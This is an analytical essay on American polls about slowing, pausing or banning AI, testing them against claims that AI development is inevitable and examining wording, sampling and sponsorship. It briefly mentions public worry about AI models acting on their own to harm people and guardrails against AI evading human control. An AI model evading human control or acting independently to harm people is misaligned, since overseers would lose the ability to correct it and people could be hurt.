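# Opinion polls on slowing or pausing AI, and what they show about inevitability

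## The claim that AI cannot be stopped, and how polls could count against it

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence, and most respondents have said they want it developed more slowly or under stricter rules. During the same period, many people who build AI, and some who fear it, have held that nobody can stop it or even slow it much. Advocates of a slowdown cite the polls as evidence against that view. Whether the polls are evidence against it depends on what exactly the view claims and what opinion surveys can measure.

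In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new American think tank, announced in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* that 72% of voters wanted AI development slowed. Two years later Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which argues that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed". In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By September he was calling for a more moderate pace, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

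Anthropic's wording is more careful. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's existence as a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety in the lead. This is a conditional statement, so it does not assert that powerful AI is coming regardless. But the bet is a good one only if the condition is likely to hold, so much of the company's case for itself relies on some form of inevitability.

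The inevitability claim, as used here, is that companies will build advanced AI at about the present pace whatever people or governments decide. A slowdown is any measure that makes development slower than it would otherwise be. A pause is a temporary halt to building systems more powerful than today's, usually until developers can show that such systems are safe. A ban is a legal prohibition on some kind of AI, with or without a condition for lifting it. These measures often target artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, or superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

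### Technical, competitive and political inevitability

People who call AI inevitable may mean that discoveries arrive once the means exist (the technical version), that if one company or country stops, another will continue (the competitive version), or that no public or government would choose to stop (the political version). Writers often mix these claims, and Amodei's January essay contains elements of all three.

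Barnett and colleagues give the technical version of the claim. They picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. They argue that once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows quickly, whoever makes it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working independently on opposite sides of the Atlantic, discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and the number zero after more than 10,000 years apart. They estimate that enough computing power to train an AI model of GPT-4's level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

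There are obvious counterexamples, and the essay discusses two. Governments stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power. The essay argues that nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas, that worked about as well, while cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. In its view, nuclear weapons are the better comparison, since nothing else does what they do and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

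Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor was indispensable, but it shows much less about prohibition, because no law stood in the way of Hall and Héroult, or of Bell and Gray. The essay also concedes that barriers can delay a technology, though not prevent it for good. A slowdown of ten or thirty years is therefore compatible with the view that AI arrives in the end. The forum post *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration* makes the same point: if people mean only that nobody can stop progress completely, then slowing it down a lot would generally be enough. So the technical version, at least as its best advocates defend it, is weaker than the inevitability claim, which is about the present pace.

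The competitive version of the claim is about pace, and it is harder to answer. Amodei argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". People outside industry share the worry. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace lists objections to slowing down that circulate among people worried about AI. One is that criticism will mostly discourage the most careful companies and leave reckless ones to build powerful AI first. Another is that "coordinating anything with the whole world seems wildly tricky".

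Rivalry between companies is a different problem from rivalry between countries, though. A national law binds every company within its reach, so a government could in principle stop a race between companies. Amodei more or less accepts this. He proposes that democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, gain a lead of a few years at most, and use some of that time to build more carefully under common rules at home. If that would work, governments can slow AI, or at least other countries' AI. The competitive version of the claim then rests on rival states, chiefly China, and on the lack of any means to enforce an agreement with them.

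The political version of the claim is that the means of slowing AI exist but nobody with the power to use them will want to. In the forum post quoted above, believers in inevitability are asked whether funding, costs and regulation really have no effect on the rate of progress, or whether the people who control them will never have the will to slow it. Amodei leans toward the second answer in his essay when he describes a "trap" in which AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, so that even simple restraints struggle to get through politics. Surveys can test this version most directly because it is a claim about people's wishes and choices.

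### The argument from the polls

Set out premise by premise, the advocates' argument runs as follows:

1. Most people want AI developed more slowly.
2. They go on wanting it when they consider the costs and the alternatives.
3. A wish of that kind can move governments.
4. Governments could in fact slow AI.

These four premises together imply that the present pace is a choice which people could make differently, and the argument needs all of them. A majority would count for little if it disappeared once respondents heard about lost jobs or a Chinese lead. Even a firm majority would have little influence if no politician feared it, and a willing government would not be enough if it had nothing to act on.

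Most advocates defend only some of the premises. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, came close to the full argument in a 2024 essay on whether the public has consented to AGI. Samuel considers three replies that defenders of the AI companies might give. The first is that people consent by using chatbots. Samuel answers that consent has to be informed and free, that many people use technology because they fear falling behind at work, and that using one AI system is not agreeing to the project of building AGI. Samuel accepts that many people want AI for particular tasks, but says polls show that most Americans do not want AGI. The second reply is that the public knows too little to guide inventors. Samuel agrees that voters should not settle the details of policy, and quotes Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, who thinks the right thing to ask them is what direction they want society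 to go in.

The remaining reply is that AI is inevitable, which Samuel calls a myth. Samuel cites the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments that researchers organised around the 1975 Asilomar conference; the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which barred states from keeping nuclear weapons in space; and the absence of human clones. Samuel also counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of restraint, while Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint. Both describe the same history, in which states limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not eliminate them. That precedent is discouraging for a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence but more encouraging for a slowdown.

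Samuel argues in large part that it is illegitimate for a few companies to impose so large a change on people who have not agreed to it. A reader can accept this and still expect the companies to do it. *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, has the same limitation. It states that "There is nothing inevitable about AGI's arrival. It is a choice", and adds that a few people are making that choice. That is an objection to how the decision is made, but it is not yet a reason to expect a different decision.

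AIPI says more about the practical premises. In its 2023 release, Colson says that harmful AI development "is not an inevitability", because policymakers can make rules about which experiments are worth the risk. AIPI also argues there that politicians have an incentive to back a slowdown because so many voters want one. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei took hope from the same public concern but noted that it had not yet turned into policy. The link between public opinion and government action is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and polls about AI cannot strengthen it by themselves.

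The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues in a 2025 chapter that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability" (if one company does not get there, another will) and gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan similarly describes inevitability as a story that the industry's self-appointed prophets promote. Both arguments concern what believing the claim does to people, and neither rests on polls. If they are right, the political version of the claim may be partly self-fulfilling, since a public that thinks it has no choice is unlikely to demand one. But showing that a belief is convenient for those who spread it does not show that it is false. Competition with China, for example, could be as fierce as Amodei fears and also be very good for business.

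### When a poll is evidence

A poll result counts against a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the result's probability if the claim is false to its probability if the claim is true. Multiplying the initial odds that the claim is false by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

Suppose someone thinks each version of the inevitability claim is as likely to be true as false, and then a poll finds that at least 70% of the public favours slowing AI. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

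| Version of the claim | Chance of such a majority if the version is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Belief in the version afterwards (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 10% | 60% | 6 | 14% |
| Competitive | 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 48% |

If no public would ever choose to slow AI, a large majority in favour of slowing it would be a surprise. A leading question or careless answers could still produce one, which is why the first figure is 10% and not zero. Such a majority is almost no evidence for or against the competitive version, because Americans might want a slowdown just as much whether or not China would race ahead if the US slowed down. The same goes for the technical version. The relevant evidence would be about chips, enforcement and the intentions of other governments.

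On the same figures, a poll that failed to find a majority of that size would have raised belief in the political version from 50% to 69%. Anyone who would have dismissed that result should not cite the opposite result as evidence against the claim.

A sceptic who thinks that people will agree to "slower" almost whatever they really want might put the chance of a large majority at 40% even if the political version is true. The ratio then drops to 1.5, and belief falls only from 50% to 40%, which is why the advocates need their premise about costs and alternatives. The claim might instead be that *governments* will never act, because there is too much money in AI. A majority for slowing AI would then be much less surprising. If the chance of one is 45% when that claim is true and 60% when it is false, belief falls from 50% to about 43%. A defender of inevitability who stops relying on the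 public's wishes and relies on government inaction has therefore conceded something, but polls weaken the new claim much less.

The ratios from repeated polls can be multiplied only if the polls' errors are independent. Two such polls with a ratio of 6 each would have a combined ratio of 36, which would leave the political version with a probability below 3%. If both polls used the same slanted question and the same sort of sample, the second would add very little evidence.

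### How pollsters arrive at a number

So a poll's weight as evidence depends on how easily its method could have produced the majority, by accident or by design.

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, they recruit people at random from the whole population, for instance from a list of home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, usually online. Opt-in panels are quicker and cheaper, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. This could matter in a survey about technology, since people who regularly answer surveys online may not have typical views of it.

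Pollsters correct for such differences by weighting. If graduates make up half of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of an answer and each non-graduate's as 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 80% of the others want AI slowed, the raw result is 70% and the weighted result is 73%. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured and has population figures for, which excludes unrecorded traits such as a general unease about machines.

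The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. If opinion is evenly split, 95 out of 100 random samples of 1,000 people would land within about 3.1 percentage points of the true figure. AIPI reported a margin of 3.3 points for its 1,001 online respondents. For an opt-in panel, the margin holds only if weighting has made the volunteers resemble the public, and for any panel it leaves out errors that come from the question. When the gap between two answers is very large, a few points of sampling error hardly matter, and the serious doubts are about how the question was worded and how respondents were selected.

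Poll questions commonly take one of two forms. A forced choice makes people pick between two options, such as slowing AI down and speeding it up. This shows people an alternative, but it can hide those who would rather leave things as they are. A support-or-oppose question asks whether people favour a single proposal, which invites agreement from anyone who sees no harm in it.

Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in how it is conducted and which results reach the press. AIPI commissioned its 2023 survey from the polling company YouGov, and says openly that it means to use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". YouGov collected the answers and AIPI published the full tables, so this does not make the numbers false. But it is a reason to want the same finding from a pollster with no stake in the result, using differently worded questions.

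Neither form of question measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. A respondent who mildly prefers slower AI counts the same as one who would change parties over it. AIPI admitted in the same release that AI was, for now, less salient than other political topics.

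## What people want, and what they expect to happen

Headlines about AI polls often merge four different answers: that AI is advancing too fast, that companies should develop it more slowly, that development should be paused, and that it should be banned. Someone who finds the pace too fast might want better laws and retraining schemes without wanting development to slow, and someone who wants companies to take more time might still oppose a law that makes them halt. The advocates' first premise is that most people want AI developed more slowly. Saying that AI is advancing too fast falls a little short of that, while supporting a pause or a ban goes beyond it.

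### Judging AI too fast

The simplest question is only about speed. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center, which takes no side on AI policy, asked a probability panel whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", with "not sure" as a fourth option. It found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May, in a regular poll sponsored by *The Economist*, and 71% of respondents answered "too fast". When it asked about the subject again three weeks later, the figure was 65% (YouGov, 2026). *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) gives the second poll's sample as 1,604 adult citizens. The respondents are volunteers from YouGov's opt-in panel, according to its notes to a July poll in the same series (YouGov, 2026).

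The most recent result comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) surveyed 2,140 adults online and by telephone about the development of AI technology in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), written for the AP, gives the full breakdown of responses.

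| Poll (2026) | Sample | Panel | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Probability | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Adult citizens | Opt-in | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | Opt-in | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Probability | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

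The drop between the two YouGov polls need not mean that anyone changed their mind. The three answers added up to 100% in early May but only 88% three weeks later, presumably because more people could say they were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion in the later poll, 74% said too fast. The same calculation raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75% and leaves AP-NORC's at about 65%. The share was lower still in a January Fox News poll, where 59% said too quickly, 33% said at the right pace and 6% said too slowly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

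Excluding undecided respondents, the polls differ by ten points or more on the size of the majority, but they all find one, and they all find that very few people want AI to go faster. Even in AP-NORC's poll, where that group was largest, people who thought AI was moving too fast outnumbered it eight to one. Sampling error cannot produce a gap that large. Volunteers with unusual views cannot explain it either, because Pew and AP-NORC used probability panels.

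The size of the party gap is less certain. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. YouGov found gaps of nine points in early May (77% against 68%) and five points three weeks later (71% against 66%). Republicans may have changed their views over the summer, since President Trump has argued against slowing down because China would gain, but the difference could also be due to the change of pollster. AP-NORC's overall margin of error is 2.9 points. If Republicans made up about two fifths of its sample, the margin for them alone would be nearly five points, so their 54% is only just a majority.

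Few of the people who say AI is moving "too fast" seem to mean that it will kill everyone. In its second poll, YouGov also tested a claim, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that no human would survive the building of a superintelligence, whoever built it. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed, so at least 43% of the sample called AI too fast without accepting that claim. Many have more ordinary worries. In early May, 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depended on. Some of these worries could be addressed without slowing AI, for example by supporting displaced workers, and a poll about speed cannot distinguish people who want such remedies from people who want a slowdown.

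### Preferring slower development

In a July 2023 AIPI poll, 72% of voters favoured slowing AI down. Only 8% preferred to speed it up, and a fifth chose neither.

The public knew less about AI then. The share of adults who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about it rose from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 48% in February 2026, though Pew shortened the question in between. About half of adults now use chatbots. If the wish for slower AI had come mainly from unfamiliarity, it should have faded as people got to know the technology, but it has not clearly done so. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. That is six points below AIPI's figure, but the questions were worded differently, so the gap does not establish a trend.

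Several other polls made people weigh speed against something else. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports the news site's annual survey with the Harris Poll, in which 77% preferred companies to build AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted quick development and faster breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. The slow option was chosen by 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. The two answers add up to 100%, so this was a forced choice, and the wording favored the slow option by pairing it with getting things right, which most people want. The 77% is therefore better evidence that people prefer care over haste than that they prefer any particular speed.

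Gallup's question is fairer because each option had a stated drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults in 2025 said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Most people in every party favored maintaining the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. The think tank has little reason to manufacture support for slower AI, so the result is more persuasive than a similar one from AIPI.

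Still, Gallup's respondents accepted slower AI development in exchange for safety rules, and may not have wanted it for its own sake. The question was also about keeping rules, so the cautious answer had the advantage of being the status quo. Support is lower when pollsters ask about adding rules. In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group surveyed 1,700 registered voters online for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to Demand Progress' *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People* (2025), 57% wanted AI companies to face more government oversight even if AI progress was slower. That is 23 points below Gallup's figure, even though the sponsor favoured regulation. The two samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that people agree more readily to keeping a rule than to adding one.

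In a Fox News survey of registered voters, about eight in ten preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

These polls support a modest version of the first premise. Most Americans would accept slower AI in exchange for safety, and when asked directly, a majority says development should slow down. Polls with different sponsors, panels and wording have found this, so the result does not rest on one shared mistake. But none of the questions specified how much slower. A respondent who wants an extra month of testing before each release counts the same as one who wants a decade's delay, and only the second preference is a problem for someone who believes AI will arrive at about the present pace.

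### Supporting a pause, and supporting a ban

Proposals for a pause or a ban are more definite. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Sanders's Senate office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Congress has not passed it.

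Within days, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

Respondents were asked whether they supported or opposed the two measures as a package. People who wanted a temporary pause but no permanent ban had to accept both or reject both, as did people who wanted to outlaw superintelligence and leave other AI alone. The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for either part on its own. It is fair evidence that a politician could propose the combination without most voters objecting.

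CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The headline is compatible with the earlier finding, although the two seem to conflict. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop superintelligence for good but other advanced AI only until rules were in place, which a voter could think of as slowing down. Many people who have never heard of superintelligence might also be happy to prohibit it while wanting ordinary AI to keep improving.

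A survey from a year earlier covered the pause and the ban separately. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, commissioned the consulting firm Bryson Gillette to question 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm contacted people by text message and through an online panel. It describes them all as randomly selected, but the mix of methods makes the sample harder to judge than Pew's. Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what most people in the field call superintelligence.

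In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Another question let people choose among several policies for expert-level AI and for superhuman AI. For expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted development halted until it is proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only once it is safe. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

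An unconditional ban on superhuman AI was thus a minority position when people could also choose milder options. The 30% who chose the ban and the 34% who chose a conditional halt add up to 64%, close to the 68% who backed the Sanders–Casar package a year later. Perhaps the same two groups made up most of that 68%, and those who would prefer a conditional halt accepted a permanent ban because the question offered nothing closer to their view. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why support for a ban was 30% in one poll and 68% in the other.

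Another reason to treat the 64% for an immediate pause with care is that respondents judged each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. In the tables of Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), "regulation like software" is among the three most popular approaches and the immediate pause is not. So at least 64% must have supported regulating AI like software, which governments regulate fairly lightly, and at least 28% must have supported both. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet the approach they supported most was heavy regulation. Some respondents probably approved of whatever sounded reasonable on its own. The question with several options is a better guide to what they wanted, and there too most people favoured a halt or a prohibition over building superhuman AI under present conditions.

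### What people expect

In the same survey, 75% of respondents expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, and 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Only 15% thought something would prevent expert-level AI, and 23% thought this of superhuman AI. The rest were unsure. About half thought companies would develop expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. The prevention figures cover both technical obstacles and government action, so the share who thought a government would stop superhuman AI is at most 23%, and probably lower.

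Many people therefore expect AI to develop in a way they do not want. If 73% favour slow, heavily regulated development and about half expect fast development with few safeguards, at least 23% must hold both views. The true overlap is likely to be larger, because 23% is the smallest overlap those figures allow. Other pairs of answers conflict less. For example, someone who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe may also expect developers to make it safe first, in which case their expectation matches their preference.

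Expectations of prevention varied a good deal between groups:

| Group | Expect prevention of expert-level AI | Expect prevention of superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 23% |
| Aged 18–54 | 20% | 28% |
| Aged 55 and over | 9% | 14% |
| Democrats | 17% | 27% |
| Independents | 8% | 18% |
| Republicans | 18% | 22% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 21% | 25% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 11% | 18% |
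| Low score on AI capabilities | 26% | 31% |
| High score on AI capabilities | 8% | 15% |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | 25% | 36% |

The scores come from a quiz about what AI can already do. High scorers were much less likely than low scorers to expect prevention, but people who called themselves knowledgeable were more likely to expect it. Bryson Gillette notes that people who claim a lot of experience with AI tend to hold views like those of low scorers, so some of them may be overrating themselves. Low scorers were also younger than average, and young people expect prevention more often, which may account for part of the difference. People who underestimate today's systems may also find it easier to imagine technical obstacles stopping the next ones.

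High scorers were also the least willing to see AI built under present conditions. Among them, 72% wanted superhuman AI never developed or developed only once it is safe, and 77% expected it to arrive, so at least 49% held both views. Among low scorers the figures were 49% and 54%, and the overlap could be as small as 3%. The conflict between what people want and what they expect is clearest among those who know most about what AI can do. Many of these respondents believed superhuman AI was coming and still wanted restraint. This is some evidence against the worry, which James O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute raise in different ways, that believing in inevitability makes people give up on restraint, though it doesn't show that these respondents would act on what they want.

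These expectations vary widely between surveys. FLI reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) found that just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. Expert-level AI and AGI are similar ideas, and Public First's question covered a longer period, yet the share expecting AGI was less than half as large. FLI's respondents had just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. This may well have persuaded some of them that both were coming.

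Bryson Gillette's summary refers to the "perceived inevitability" of development, which is a stronger claim than the answers support. Someone who expects companies to build superhuman AI may believe that Congress could stop them but won't. Public First came closer to measuring perceived inevitability by asking whether slowing AI development was possible at all. It found Americans of both parties "torn" on that question, and on whether slowing down would be worth it if China took the lead.

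The public's forecasts are weak evidence about whether AI can be stopped, because most people know little about chip supply or the Chinese government's intentions. They know something about their own government, though, and in February 2026 Pew found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. People who want AI slowed but expect that it won't be may be predicting what the government will do more than what the technology will do.

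## Whether the wish survives other wordings, costs and rival issues

The advocates' second premise is that people still want slower development when they consider the costs and the alternatives. The best tests come from pollsters who ask similar questions in different ways.

### Wordings of a six-month pause

Soon after FLI's open letter of March 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked what they thought of "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of these adults, 69% supported the pause, including 41% strongly, and 13% opposed it.

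That question gave only the signatories' side. A few days later YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions. One repeated the original, one added the critics' reply that AI research could bring great social and economic benefits, and one gave no arguments. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried a more neutral wording on 2,444 adults. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, summarised the opposing view of others, and offered a neutral answer.

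| Question (April 2023) | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, signatories' fears, first poll | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, signatories' fears, second poll | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities, more neutral wording | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

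YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but its test could have missed a moderate effect. Only about 333 people answered each version in its second poll, so the difference between any two versions has a margin of error of about seven points. The biggest change was in support for the original question, which fell from 69% to 61% in about a week even though the wording stayed the same. That is more than sampling error would normally produce. YouGov had changed the order of its questions, and people in the second poll had just been thinking about whether AI might wipe out humanity. One would expect that to raise support for a pause, but support fell. A single figure from any of these polls could easily be several points too high or too low for unknown reasons.

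The neutral option explains little of Rethink Priorities' lower result. It mostly gave undecided people another answer to choose, since 24% took no side in that poll, compared with 20% or 21% in YouGov's second poll. Among people who did take a side, support was still five to nine points lower. The more even-handed wording or the different panel may account for that. Wording affects the size of the lead, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every version, by two to one in the version least favourable to a pause and by five to one in the most favourable.

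### Agreeing with a statement

Some surveys ask people how much they agree with a statement, which may inflate support because some respondents agree with almost anything. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, put many such statements to 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, as part of the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. A later summary, *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, reports that 49% thought AI development was too fast but 71% supported public campaigns to slow it down, two results that look inconsistent.

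About half of the gap comes from how the researchers counted people without an opinion. The 71% excludes them, while the 49% is a share of all respondents, including the 19% who were uncertain about the pace. Excluding that 19% raises the share who thought development too fast to 60% and narrows the gap to 11 points.

The form of the question may explain some of the rest. People judged the pace by choosing between "too fast", "too slow" and "fine", but they judged the campaigns on an agreement scale, and the researchers counted even "somewhat agree" as support. The survey offers a check on this, since 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", but 37% agreed when it began "I oppose" instead. These add up to 108%, so roughly 8% or more must have agreed with both statements.

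A simple correction is to average the 71% with the 63% who did not agree that they opposed such regulation, which gives 67%. This treats people who contradicted themselves as evenly divided. On that estimate, the format added about four points, far too few to create the majority. Some of the contradictions may also be misreadings, because a statement about opposing something that slows something else down is confusing.

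If people tend to agree with whatever statement a poll gives them, they should also be more likely to agree with one in favour of AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports responses to such a statement. Since April 2024 the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree that "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and scored their answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average was 0.99, or about "somewhat agree", over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30 days to the end of May 2026. Support appears to have risen until about April 2025 and then fallen by nearly a point a year, and Jones predicted that it would be close to zero by December 2026.

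In the spring of 2026, Americans on average still leaned slightly towards further AI development, while most people told Pew and YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. These views are consistent if people want AI to keep improving, but more slowly. Jones infers that rapid progress has "not yet" created a desire to pause AI, but the survey had no question about a pause, and YouGov polls had found majorities in favour of a pause three years earlier. The survey's sample is also less representative than those of the large pollsters. Only about 5% of its respondents were 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of American adults.

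People may also have different things in mind when they answer different questions about AI. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People who already distrust AI may be more likely to bring up society, so this doesn't show that thinking about society turns people against AI. But it does suggest why a general question about AI, which many people answer with ChatGPT in mind, can get a friendlier response than a question about where the technology is heading.

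### Offering people something else

None of the pause questions offered people another way to make AI safer. In June 2026 AIPI did so, and published the results in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels to choose between policies in pairs. The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and their users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
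- **Mandatory standards:** Companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Temporary ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that they would be safe. AIPI calls this a ban, but it is a pause in the sense used here.

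| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Mandatory standards beat both of the other policies, and the temporary ban beat no regulation. Voters as a group therefore rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Such a ranking is not always possible, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

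Individual voters may rank the policies differently from the group as a whole, but the results limit how much they can differ. The 78% and the 66% who chose standards must overlap by at least 44 points, so at least 44% of voters preferred standards to both of the other policies. At most 21% ranked the ban first. At least two thirds of the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

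Most voters therefore prefer a pause to no regulation, but do not prefer it to mandatory standards. The 63% for the temporary ban is close to YouGov's 57% to 61% in April 2023, and to the 64% who backed an immediate pause in FLI's survey. Neither YouGov nor FLI named an alternative in those questions, so respondents may have been comparing a pause with carrying on as before. AIPI interprets its 63% as mainly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

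This is a bigger problem for people campaigning for a pause than for those who say the public wants a slowdown, because mandatory standards could slow development too. A rule requiring companies to prevent their models from evading human control might delay a release by weeks or years, depending on how strictly a regulator applied it. But AIPI did not mention a delay when describing the standards, so the 78% who chose them had not agreed to one.

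Other questions in the survey did mention drawbacks. Mandatory safety tests before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, even though respondents read that opponents thought the tests would slow innovation. Government testing for national security risks had 59% support and 23% opposition, after a warning that it could slow American AI development. Working with other countries on shared safety standards had the least support, at 55% to 26%, after respondents read that China and other adversaries might continue "developing AI without restrictions". The policies differed as well as the objections, so the mention of China may not fully explain the lower support. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every case.

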